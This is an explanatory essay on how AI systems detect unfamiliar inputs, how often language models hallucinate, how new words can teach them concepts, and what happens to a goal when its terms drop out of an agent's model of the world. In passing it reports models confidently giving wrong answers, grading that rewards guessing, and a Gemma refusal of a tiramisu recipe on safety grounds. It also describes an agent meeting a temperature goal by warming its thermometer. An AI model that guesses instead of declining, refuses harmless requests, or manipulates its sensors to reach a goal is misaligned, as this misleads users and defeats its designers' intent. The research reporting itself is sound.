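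For the image with the strongest novelty signal, object-related features lowered the logit by 7.53. Of this, 6.23 came from features that normally respond to the object and count in favour of the class, and 1.11 came from features that become more active when the object is missing and count against the class. Everything else contributed 0.18. This image was the most favourable case, but across all 857 images, the features that normally respond to the object accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score.

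The images with the weakest signals are more worrying because the new objects in them activated the familiar features more strongly than the average known object did, which left the detector no basis for flagging them.

### When a new object has familiar features

A made-up classifier shows how this happens. Its class "bicycle" depends on four features: a spoked wheel, a saddle, a handlebar and pedals. Each adds 2 to the logit when present. The example ignores the other classes, and the detector flags any image whose highest logit is below 5.

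| Object | Familiar features seen | Logit | Detector's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | all four | 8 | known, correctly |
| Hoverboard | none | 0 | new, correctly |
| Tricycle | all four | 8 | known, wrongly |
| Bicycle half hidden by a hedge | wheel and pedals | 4 | new, wrongly |

The tricycle passes because no feature counts wheels. Moving the threshold doesn't help, since the bicycle and the tricycle both score 8. The half-hidden bicycle fails, even though it is an ordinary bicycle, because the detector can't distinguish a missing feature from a hidden one.

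Later work has confirmed that close relatives of known classes are hardest to detect. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) tests this with new classes at increasing distances from the known ones in a tree of labels. It uses the term "familiarity trap" for classifiers' tendency to mistake very similar new classes for known ones with high confidence. Even so, detectors that use the overall strength of a network's features have continued to show promise on larger tests, where a method that had led the standard benchmarks struggled.

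Dietterich and Guyer suggest training networks to learn more specific features of objects, because new classes would be less likely to activate them. A feature that counted wheels would distinguish the tricycle from known classes. But a developer who adds it has already thought of the distinction, and the next new vehicle may differ in some other way.

### Known and unknown names

In language models, the best-studied form of unfamiliarity is an unknown name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for an internal sign that a model recognises a name. They asked two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest.

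They examined the models with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an internal state as a combination of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction serves as a possible feature. For every feature they calculated

s = (share of unknown entities that activate it) − (share of known entities that activate it)

They did this separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature whose lowest score among the four was highest. A feature that responded only to obscure basketball players would score about zero for songs, so it would not be chosen. They found a feature for known entities in the same way, with the two shares swapped.

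In the smaller model, the feature for unknown entities activated on the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and on "Turquoise Submarine", an invented Beatles song. The researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training cutoff. As expected, the unknown-entity features were active more often and the known-entity features less often, though some of the titles may have appeared in the training data.

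To find out whether the model uses these features, the researchers added them to its internal state:

x_new = x + αd

where x is the state, d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength. They asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma 2 100 questions about unknown entities. With the unknown-entity direction added, it declined to answer almost all of them. The same change also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. The known-entity direction had a weaker effect and reduced refusals only slightly, but it did lead the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist.

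These interventions are blunt, because the added direction was about twice as large as the state. A more convincing test altered the model's weights so that no layer could write in the unknown-entity direction, and the model then refused much less often. The larger Gemma 2 and a Llama model showed similar but weaker effects.

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before the further training that turns it into a chatbot and encourages it to decline some questions. That training apparently connected refusal to recognition features the model already had. The unknown-entity feature also disrupts recall directly, by weakening attention to the name in later parts of the network that retrieve facts about it.

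### Refusal by default

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, declining to answer appears to be the default. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active whenever a user makes a request, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. Features for known entities and known answers suppress this group. When a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates these suppressing features, and the model answers "basketball". The unknown name "Michael Batkin" doesn't cause this suppression, so the model apologises instead.

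Interventions support much of this account. Strengthening the known-answer features in the question about Batkin makes the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them in the question about Jordan sometimes makes it answer with a word like "Hypothetical" instead of a sport. But activating the unknown-name features alone does not make the model decline the question about Jordan, and the interventions that work are much stronger than the features' normal activity, so the features identified so far are probably only part of the mechanism.

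The arrangement can fail when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When a user asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a well-known paper that Karpathy did not write. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the features for known entities and answers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline. When asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without any intervention.

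A model can also recognise something and still have learned the wrong facts about it. In Arabic, the smaller Gemma 2 confidently says the Eiffel Tower is in Dubai, and steering with its recognition features works on that answer too. A familiar name about which the model has a missing or wrong fact resembles the tricycle in the made-up example, because the sign that should prompt caution depends on something the model recognises.

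### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures how often they answer questions wrongly when they could have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's original set of 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The models have no web search or other tools. They are told to answer only if they are confident, and that declining is better than giving a wrong answer.

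Another model then grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, one question asks for the heating value of a type of coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect. If c, p, i and a are the numbers of responses of each kind, in that order, the test defines

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

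This is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get fully right. Correct answers don't enter into it. A separate net score subtracts the wrong answers from the correct ones:

net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The current version, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes, keeps the definition of the hallucination rate but drops questions that had become too easy.

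In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. The Claude and GPT models were set to maximum effort, and the Gemini models to high effort.

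A rate of 50 percent doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. If A is the share of all questions answered correctly and h the hallucination rate, wrong answers make up h(1 − A) of all questions. The published net score for Claude Opus 5.5 is 48, which allows an estimate of A:

A = (0.48 + 0.50) / (1 + 0.50) ≈ 0.65

The same calculation for the two Gemini models uses their published accuracy. In percent:

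| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, out of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 4 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 11 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65 | 50 | about 17 |

Opus 5.5 therefore answered more questions correctly than Carbon but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer harms the user.

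Other measures give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 percent and, within hours, 2 percent. Artificial Analysis put the same model at 50 percent. Readers can't learn much from a hallucination rate unless they know which questions the testers asked and which responses they counted.

Even with a clear definition, a wrong answer can be learned rather than guessed. A model that learned a wrong date from its training text may repeat it with no internal sign of doubt. The measure counts that answer the same as an invented one.

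### Do training and grading reward guessing?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that normal training objectives would produce some errors even if the training text contained none. One of their examples is Adam Kalai's birthday. No general rule connects a person's name with a date of birth, so a model that hasn't learned the date can produce a plausible one but can't work out the right one. They also asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation, and none gave the right title or year.

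Later training could teach models to decline such questions, but Kalai and colleagues think common tests discourage this. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right has a better expected score than declining. Jackson and colleagues adopt this argument and designed their net score to remove the incentive to guess.

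Suppose a test subtracts k points for a wrong answer, and the model's answer has a probability q of being right. Its expected score is

q − k(1 − q)

Declining scores zero, so answering pays only if

q > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty (k = 0), guessing is worthwhile whenever there is any chance of being right. AA-Omniscience uses k = 1, so a model should answer only if it is more likely than not to be right. Suppose a model guesses the birthdays of 365 people about whom it knows nothing. On average, it gets one right and 364 wrong. Ordinary grading gives it one point more than a model that declines every time, but with k = 1 it scores 363 points less.

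Some of the evidence fits the argument well, including Kang and colleagues' finding that a change in training can turn a model's random guesses into refusals. Current models also differ greatly in how often they guess, which suggests that high rates of guessing are avoidable. In September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's overall index, and Artificial Analysis attributed the gains partly to fewer hallucinations (*Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Developers can therefore improve a model's benchmark score by reducing hallucinations.

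But a better scoring rule only sets how confident a model should be before it answers, without indicating how likely a given answer is to be right. On AA-Omniscience, many models give wrong answers despite instructions to decline when unsure. Some may have learned a habit of guessing that the instructions don't override, and others may assign high confidence to their wrong answers. Changing the scoring rule addresses the guessing habit more directly than the misplaced confidence.

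Penalties for wrong answers can also make declining to answer too rewarding. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would have scored zero and placed fourth among the 36 models they originally tested. The most cautious model still attempted 42 percent of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65 percent.

Another difficulty is how these theories define an error. *Innovation* (2026) examines a mathematical framework that Kalai and Vempala published in 2024. In it, a statement is a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. This definition is convenient for proving theorems about models that imitate documents, but it is less suited to missing concepts, because a correct statement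 that used a new distinction would count as a hallucination.

### Unknown names and inadequate categories

When a model declines a question about Michael Batkin, it has the concepts the question uses, such as person, sport and playing a sport, and lacks only a fact. Recognising that its categories are inadequate is a different task. The atom-only system would have to detect that "type 6" covers two kinds of atom it should distinguish, even though it can classify every atom it is given.

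There is little direct evidence that language models can tell when they lack a concept. Ferrando and colleagues warn that the awareness they found may apply only to recalling facts, not to other kinds of self-knowledge. AA-Omniscience doesn't test this ability either, because its questions have short answers that use established terms.

Novelty detection in images comes closer, since a detector that flags a hoverboard has found something outside its list of classes. However, it relies on the features it already has, so it can't detect that a feature is missing, as the tricycle example shows.

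New meanings of old words, such as "ice" for petrol cars parked at electric chargers, raise the same problem in language. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, models assigned these words the highest probability but defined and translated them worst. The warning from low probability was therefore weakest where models most needed a new concept.

Prediction errors offer a possible way out, because they can reveal a difference that the model's categories leave out. To use them, a system has to separate a hidden difference from ordinary noise. The atom-only system could weigh each diamond twice. Let h be the amount by which a diamond's true weight differs from the system's prediction, and let r₁ and r₂ be the random errors of the scale. The two prediction errors are then

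e₁ = h + r₁ and e₂ = h + r₂

The average of e₁ · e₂ over many diamonds equals the average of h² if the scale's errors are independent and average zero. For example, if half the diamonds are 1 milligram heavier than predicted and half are 1 milligram lighter, the average product is 1, however noisy the scale is. The average is 0 if every diamond weighs what the system predicts.

A result well above zero would show that the errors are tied to the diamonds rather than due to chance. It would not yet show that the categories caused them, since the system may have miscounted the atoms in some diamonds or used a scale that always reads too high. If a recount and a second scale left the result unchanged, the system would have good reason to look for a property that its records omit, though these checks wouldn't identify that property as the number of neutrons.

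## Can a new word supply the missing concept?

A new word can get a model to do reliably what it could nearly do already. Researchers have taught models invented words through definitions, example sentences and direct training, and some of these words steer a model's answers very well. But the models already had most of the concepts involved, so the experiments are weaker evidence about missing concepts than they seem. Four chess grandmasters, by contrast, appear to have learned ideas from a machine without any new words.

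### Defining a word in the prompt

*WinoDict* (Eisenschlos, Cole and colleagues, 2022) tested whether models could learn an invented word from a definition. It used sentences such as "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" are the councilmen, but if "advocated" replaced "feared", "they" would be the demonstrators, so a reader has to understand the verb to know who "they" are. The researchers replaced the key word with an invented one, such as "plested", added a dictionary definition, and checked which reading the model gave a higher probability. Guessing would be right half the time.

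The best model, Google's PaLM, was right on 78.6 percent of the sentences from one collection when given definitions of the invented words, compared with 95.6 percent when the sentences contained the original words. People scored 91.7 percent with the invented words. Without a definition, PaLM scored 52 percent. With a synonym instead of a definition, it scored 88.4 percent, probably because it could swap one word for another. The words with the longest definitions were the hardest.

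All these invented words stood for ordinary English ones, so PaLM could have solved the task by working out which familiar word the definition described. To check this, the researchers wrote twenty more sentences using the meanings of foreign words that have no single English equivalent, such as the Spanish *estrenar*, to wear something for the first time. PaLM scored 76 percent on these. The lack of an English equivalent evidently didn't hinder the model much once it had a definition, though twenty sentences are too few to reveal small differences.

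*CoLLEGe* (Teehan, Lake and Ren, 2024) used a second network to turn example sentences for a new word into an embedding that Llama 2 could use. The network read the sentences with the word blanked out, averaged its representations of them, and converted the average into the embedding. To test this, the researchers replaced every answer option in 44 vocabulary questions with a new token. The questions came from a preparation book for the GRE, a US exam for graduate school applicants. With four example sentences per word, Llama 2 got 44.5 percent right using the generated embeddings. It got 21.8 percent when the sentences were in the prompt and the new tokens had random embeddings, and 75 percent with the real words. The comparison with prompting is a little unfair, since a token with a random embedding can itself disrupt a model.

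The generated embeddings often lacked detail. From one sentence about a therapist treating migraines, Llama 2 defined acupressure as "a substance that is used to heal or soothe" part of the body. This definition correctly linked acupressure to healing but called it a substance instead of a technique. Many of the partly correct answers in KoAGE also had the right general area but the wrong category.

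### Learning a pattern without being able to use it

A model can also form a suitable representation from its prompt and then fail to apply it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave familiar words a new relation to one another. They placed 16 or 25 unrelated words on a grid and showed the model only a list made by moving at random from each word to a neighbouring one. They also arranged words along a line and showed the model only a list of random pairs of neighbours.

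In four open-weight models, the internal representations came to match the hidden arrangement as the list grew longer. Words closer together on the grid had more similar representations. The researchers then tested whether the models could use these representations.

In the first test, the models had to name a word that could come next in the list. They usually named a valid neighbour when their answer continued the list directly, but did much worse when the list was in the user's message and a few formatting tokens separated it from the answer. Their representations of the grid were just as good in both cases.

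In the second test, the prompt also contained up to ten examples of a rule, such as "answer with the word two places below". If "city" is above "moon" and "moon" is above "wing", the answer to "city" is "wing", although those two words never appear next to each other in the list. On the smaller grid, the open-weight models were right about 40 percent of the time, both with this rule and with a simpler one that moved one place. For the simpler rule, that is only slightly better than picking a neighbour at random, which would score 33 percent. Some models exceeded 75 percent when the prompt gave each word's coordinates, so the rule itself wasn't the main difficulty.

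Such representations, which Lepori and colleagues call "inert", encode a concept without linking it to what the model does. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which write out their reasoning before answering, did better on lines, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models made almost no mistakes once the prompt described the grid. Newer models may do better, but all of these models used a definition or description in plain words much more easily than a pattern they had to find themselves.

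### Training a single embedding

Neologism learning stores a new word in the model so that nobody has to define it again in each prompt. Hewitt and colleagues proposed the method in their position paper of February 2025, and Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested it in detail that October. It has five steps:

1. Add a token to the model's list and give it the embedding of an ordinary word unrelated to the concept, such as "single".
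2. Freeze all the model's other weights.
3. Collect questions and add a request containing the new word to each, such as "Give me a ~short answer". Pair each question with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
4. Adjust the new embedding, and nothing else, to make the first kind of response more probable.
5. Use the word in ordinary sentences.

To write the objective, let x be a prompt, y⁺ the response that shows the concept and y⁻ the other one. Let p be the model with the new embedding and p₀ the original model. The change in a response's log-probability is

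a(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

and training chooses the embedding that minimises the average over all examples of

−log σ(β[a(y⁺) − a(y⁻)]) − log σ(β · a(y⁺))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) and β is a constant. The first term gets smaller as y⁺ gains on y⁻. By itself it would allow both to become less probable, as long as y⁻ fell further. The second term discourages this, because it gets smaller only when y⁺ itself becomes more probable.

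The position paper describes three small trials with Google's Gemma. In the first, the researchers asked for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. With the ordinary wording, none of the answers met the requirement, but many did when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the request. In the second, the researchers trained a word for variety. When asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 percent chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten truly random guesses would have a 69 percent chance (1 − (8/9)¹⁰). The trained word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

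The third word was meant to teach people something about Gemma. Gemma rated its own answers, and the researchers trained the word on the ones it rated highly. Gemma's ratings averaged 3.8 out of 5 when it was asked for answers that were "extremely" good in this sense, and 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not" good ones. In response to one "extremely not" request, Gemma refused to give a tiramisu recipe on safety grounds. Refusals were often its lowest-rated answers, but people could have learned that from the ratings alone.

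For the later study, the researchers trained words for seven simple concepts in a small version of Gemma 3, using 2,100 examples for each. They measured success by

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the training examples for "single sentence" averaged 1.2. With the new word, Gemma's answers averaged about two sentences, closing 98 percent of the gap. The average across the seven concepts was 92 percent, and only the word for long answers did badly, at 36 percent. Words for five more specific concepts, such as references to islands or to payments, also worked well.

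### The model's account of its own word

Gemma had encountered each new word only in requests for answers, without a definition, but it could still describe what some of the words meant. It defined the word for wrong answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

A plausible description may still have nothing to do with the word's effect, so the researchers replaced the word with the description and measured the result. They used single-word synonyms that Gemma had suggested, and longer descriptions that Gemini had compiled from Gemma's answers to twelve questions. The share of the gap closed, in percent, was:

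| Concept | New word | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36 | 39 | 24 |
| Short answers | 105 | 110 | 58 |
| Single sentence | 98 | 98 | 86 |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103 | 32 | 5 |
| Flattery | 103 | 100 | 33 |
| Refusal | 95 | 76 | 44 |
| Wrong answers | 103 | 127 | 24 |

A high score doesn't prove that a description has the same meaning as the word. The training examples for wrong answers were factually wrong or fatally flawed, but the long description recommends replies such as a single random word or a string of characters. A judge will rate such replies as very wrong, which may be why the description scored 127 percent. A person who wanted a convincing false answer, however, would not get one.

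The synonyms are also less informative because Gemma seems partly to have described the word that the researchers started from. Four of the new words started from the embedding of "single". For one of these, the word for frequent use of "like", Gemma's synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The word for short answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact" and "precise".

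The strangest synonym was "lack", which Gemma listed for the new word for single-sentence answers. Gemma's output also wrongly defined the new word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without". When the researchers prompted Gemma with "give me a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing 65 percent of the gap. "Lack" also reduced the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4.

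Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because their effect on models seems unrelated to what they mean to people. "Lack" also affects Gemini, so its effect isn't just an accident of Gemma's new embedding. It is less certain that the word is machine-only, since the researchers relied on their own sense of what it means. A person asked for a "lack answer" might also guess that something should be left out.

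### Comparison with fine-tuning

The usual way to give a model a lasting new behaviour is to train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (December 2025), Park, Ramamurthi and Terry compared fine-tuning the model Mistral 7B with training new words for it. They trained one word to produce answers under 50 words and another to produce answers suitable for young schoolchildren. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable numbers to a frozen model. This set had about 3.4 million numbers, 832 times the 4,096 in a single word's embedding.

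| Method | Short answers: average words | Child-friendliness, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 303.1 | 3.0 |
| Training examples | 41.2 | 7.5 |
| Plain instruction | 54.7 | 6.9 |
| New word | 53.0 | 6.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 346.3 | 5.7 |
| Both new words together | 81.7 | 4.1 |

The new words beat fine-tuning on both tasks. The fine-tuned model's average of 346 words is misleading because the model sometimes repeated itself until it reached the length limit, and its median answer had 75.5 words. Park and colleagues consider the comparison limited because they used the same training settings for both methods and did not look for the best ones for fine-tuning.

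The plain instruction matters more for the question of missing concepts. It worked about as well as the new word for short answers and better for child-friendly ones, so Mistral evidently already had both concepts and could apply them when asked. When a request used both new words, the answers mostly stayed short but lost most of the gain in child-friendliness.

When asked to describe the child-friendly word, Mistral sometimes invented other words, including "poornessily", which it explained as making things simple and easy to understand. The researchers suspect these were failed attempts to write the trained word.

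### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues worked in the other direction, transferring concepts from machine to human. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of their chess study, describes how they found concepts without deciding in advance what to look for.

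AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it preferred and compared it with a clearly worse one. If z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's internal states after t moves of each, they looked for a direction v by solving

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

leaving aside the useless answer v = 0. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it tends to leave most of them at zero. The direction found this way is one on which the good plan scores higher throughout. They also included worse continuations that split off from the good plan later, to reduce the chance of finding a meaningless direction.

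Next they discarded concepts that they couldn't teach to another AI agent. They showed the agent positions that illustrated each concept and checked whether it improved faster at playing such positions. To test for novelty, they compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. In two of the network's late layers, positions from AlphaZero's games varied along more independent directions than positions from human games. They searched those layers and kept only concepts that included information specific to AlphaZero's games.

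In one example, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened king. Most players would capture a pawn and continue the attack. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to the back row and slowly moves its pieces to the other side of the board. Only this plan keeps White's advantage, although it seems to give Black time to recover. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, and warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

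The four grandmasters, all current or former holders of a world championship title, received no verbal explanation of the concepts. They first tried to find the best moves by themselves, then studied AlphaZero's moves in positions that illustrated the same concepts. Afterwards, their moves matched AlphaZero's more often. Their comments also suggested that they understood its plans.

With only four players, this is encouraging but weak evidence. If each player were equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would improve by chance in one of every sixteen such studies, on average. The study also had no untaught players for comparison, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from practice or easier positions. And a player could match AlphaZero more often after learning only a general lesson, such as to consider quiet moves before obvious captures. To rule that out,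 researchers would need to teach some players one concept and test them on another.

### Do people and models need new words?

One objection to inventing words is that existing ones suffice if people use longer phrases. In their position paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that it may be possible to describe any concept this way, but reply that long descriptions make communication clumsy and are hard to combine. Without the word "house", for instance, nobody could form "houseboat" or "courthouse".

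The experiments mostly favour the objection for concepts that people already have. Plain instructions worked about as well as Park and colleagues' trained words, or better. Gemma's long descriptions closed 83 percent of the gap on average, close to the 92 percent for the words themselves. The main failure was for frequent use of "like", but English can express that concept perfectly well, as "use the word 'like' as often as possible". The best counterexample is Gemma's failure to write long answers when asked, which a trained word partly corrected. WinoDict also offers some support for short words, since PaLM did better with a synonym than with a definition.

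The objection is weaker for concepts that only a machine has, because nobody knows which longer phrase would describe them. A new word can then serve as a provisional label. Calling a unit in a network "sentiment" suggests that it works like human sentiment, while an unfamiliar name reminds researchers that they still have to find out how it works. But such a label, like a translator's loan word, refers to the concept without explaining it. The grandmasters learned from examples, which a name for the manoeuvre wouldn't have replaced.

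A second objection is that human and machine concepts will converge on their own as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models will probably keep making mistakes on adversarial inputs that people can't make sense of, and that superhuman systems will have more concepts that people lack.

Evidence from chess is mixed. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found many human concepts in AlphaZero, which was trained without human games. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 percent accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 percent in deeper layers. The deeper layers may have lost the human concepts or represent them in a form that the test missed, as happened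 with the first probes for Othello. Neither result shows what happens as a network grows.

Hewitt and colleagues made a more direct comparison by putting ten examples of a concept in the prompt instead of training a word. Across five of the seven concepts, the small Gemma closed only 46 percent of the gap, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash closed 96 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86 percent. Stronger models thus need less help to learn what people mean by a new word, but this doesn't help people learn the machine's concepts any faster.

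### Was the concept added or only found?

Neologism learning changes only the new word's embedding, so the frozen weights must already be able to produce any behavior the word elicits. No new word could make the atom-only system distinguish a carbon-14 diamond from an ordinary one, because the system's records of the two are identical and the word's embedding would be the same for both.

A new word can do more in a text model, because different prompts almost always lead to different internal states. The word's embedding can also add information. Someone could presumably train an embedding that makes a model write a telephone number that was not in its original training data, using digits it could already write.

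Most of the trained words clearly stood for concepts the model already had. For the five more specific concepts, Gemma itself generated the training examples after the researchers described each concept to it, so it could already produce what the new word was supposed to teach it.

The best candidate for an added concept is one that no simple English instruction conveys. Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word, "likely", for responses that Gemini rates as more probable than a reference response. They trained it together with words for short responses and for responses with many numbers. Gemma succeeded 67 percent of the time with the new word, compared with 28 percent when given five examples in the prompt instead.

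However, 63 percent of those responses were also short. The trained word for "short" produced likely responses even more often, 72 percent of the time, so much of what Gemma learned as "likely" may have been "short". But when the researchers asked for numbers alone, only 10 percent of the responses were likely, compared with 24 percent when they added "likely". Hardly any were short in either case, so the word seems to carry some information beyond brevity, though Gemma still failed on three out of four of these combined requests.

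A word that works in only one kind of sentence does not supply a concept, if a concept is a distinction that a model can use across many situations. Words trained with a single phrasing closed about 100 percent of the gap with that phrasing, but 75 percent with varied phrasings and 52 percent when a request contained two of these words. Training with more phrasings raised the last two figures to 96 and 76 percent. All these scores measure what the model writes, and a model could learn to write short answers on request without learning to recognise one. Asking the model which texts by other people fit the new word would be a better test.

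It is also unclear how much the grandmasters expanded their set of concepts. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against traditional principles. The players may have formed something new by combining ideas they already had, as an English speaker does when someone explains *estrenar*. A concept with an unfamiliar part, like neutrons for the atom-only system, would be a harder test.

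## What happens to a goal when its terms drop out of the agent's ontology?

If an agent's goal refers to things in its model of the world, the agent can't evaluate the goal after switching to a model that doesn't contain them. Researchers call this an ontological crisis. To keep pursuing the goal, the agent needs it translated into the new model's terms, which may involve choices that the goal's designers never considered. Translation may be much easier for agents that learn human concepts from people, but researchers disagree about how much that helps.

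### A goal defined on the wrong model

Programmers can state a goal as a utility function, which gives each possible state of the world a number, higher for better states. Such a function is defined only for the states of one model of the world. As de Blanc (2011) explained in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, if U assigns numbers to the states of an old model O₀ and the agent adopts a new model O₁, U has no value for any state of O₁.

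His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The region still exists and can still be warm or cold, but the agent no longer has a rule for deciding which states are better.

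Programmers can avoid the crisis by defining the goal entirely in terms of sensory input, because the set of possible inputs stays the same whichever model the agent uses. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, always tries to maximise the numbers it receives through a reward channel. But an agent can reach such a goal by manipulating its sensors. If the goal is a thermometer reading of 20 degrees, the agent can warm the thermometer and leave the room cold. De Blanc rejects this solution because people who build agents care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes.

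### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposed translating the utility function instead, and tested the idea on a very small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end it stays where it is. It can sense whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares.

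The translation is a map φ from the new model to the old one. For each of the five new squares, φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each of the four old ones. A computer search from random starting values found several candidate maps, and this was the best from ten runs:

| | New 1 | New 2 | New 3 | New 4 | New 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
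| Old 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends match the ends, and the new middle square counts as old square 2 or old square 3 with roughly equal probability.

To choose φ, de Blanc also looked for a map in the other direction, which he called φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. He wanted each model to be able to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent starts on a new square, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of a move there and translates the result back. This detour should give the same answer as predicting the move directly in the new model. The translated squares should also produce the same sensor readings. In symbols,

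φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ for each move x, and A₀ φ ≈ A₁

where T holds the probabilities of ending up on each square after a move, A holds the probabilities of each sensor reading, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. De Blanc required the same in the opposite direction, and the search adjusted both maps to make the total mismatch as small as possible.

The fit is good in some places and poor in others. A move right from new square 1 should lead to square 2, and the detour gives that result a probability of 0.715. A move right from square 3 should lead to square 4, but the detour gives square 4 a probability of only 0.36 and square 5 about 0.50. No map could make the fit perfect, because a model with four squares can't represent five positions separately.

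The translated utility of a new square is the average utility of the old squares it might correspond to:

U₁(new) = Σ φ(old, new) · U₀(old), summed over the old squares

The goal "stand at the right end" gives old square 4 a utility of 1 and the others 0, so the new utilities are the fourth row of the table:

(0, 0, 0, 0, 1)

The agent should walk to the new right end, which is what most people would expect.

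Now suppose the goal had been "stand on the third square". The old utilities are then (0, 0, 1, 0), and the third row of the table gives

(0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0)

In the old corridor, the third square from the left was also the square next to the right end, so the programmer never had to say which description they meant. The translation strongly favours the square next to the right end, so the agent should now stand on the fourth square. If the programmer chose the third square because it has a charging point two steps from the left end, the agent will walk past the charging point.

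The fitting criterion doesn't take the programmer's reasons into account. It matches new square 4 to old square 3 because one move right from either reaches the end. The agent's sensors don't help either, since they give the same reading on every square between the ends.

De Blanc observed that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the original information. That holds for the ends, but by his figures the new middle square maps back to itself only 28 percent of the time. De Blanc also called the method ad hoc. It requires both models to have the same sensors and moves, and it takes too much computation for large models.

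### The diamond maximiser

The atom-only system comes from a thought experiment about another simple goal. In 2015, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute posed the problem of writing a program to create as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. According to Arbital, he chose diamond because it seems easy to define. The program only has to count carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. If even this goal is hard to specify, the complexity of human values can't be the only difficulty.

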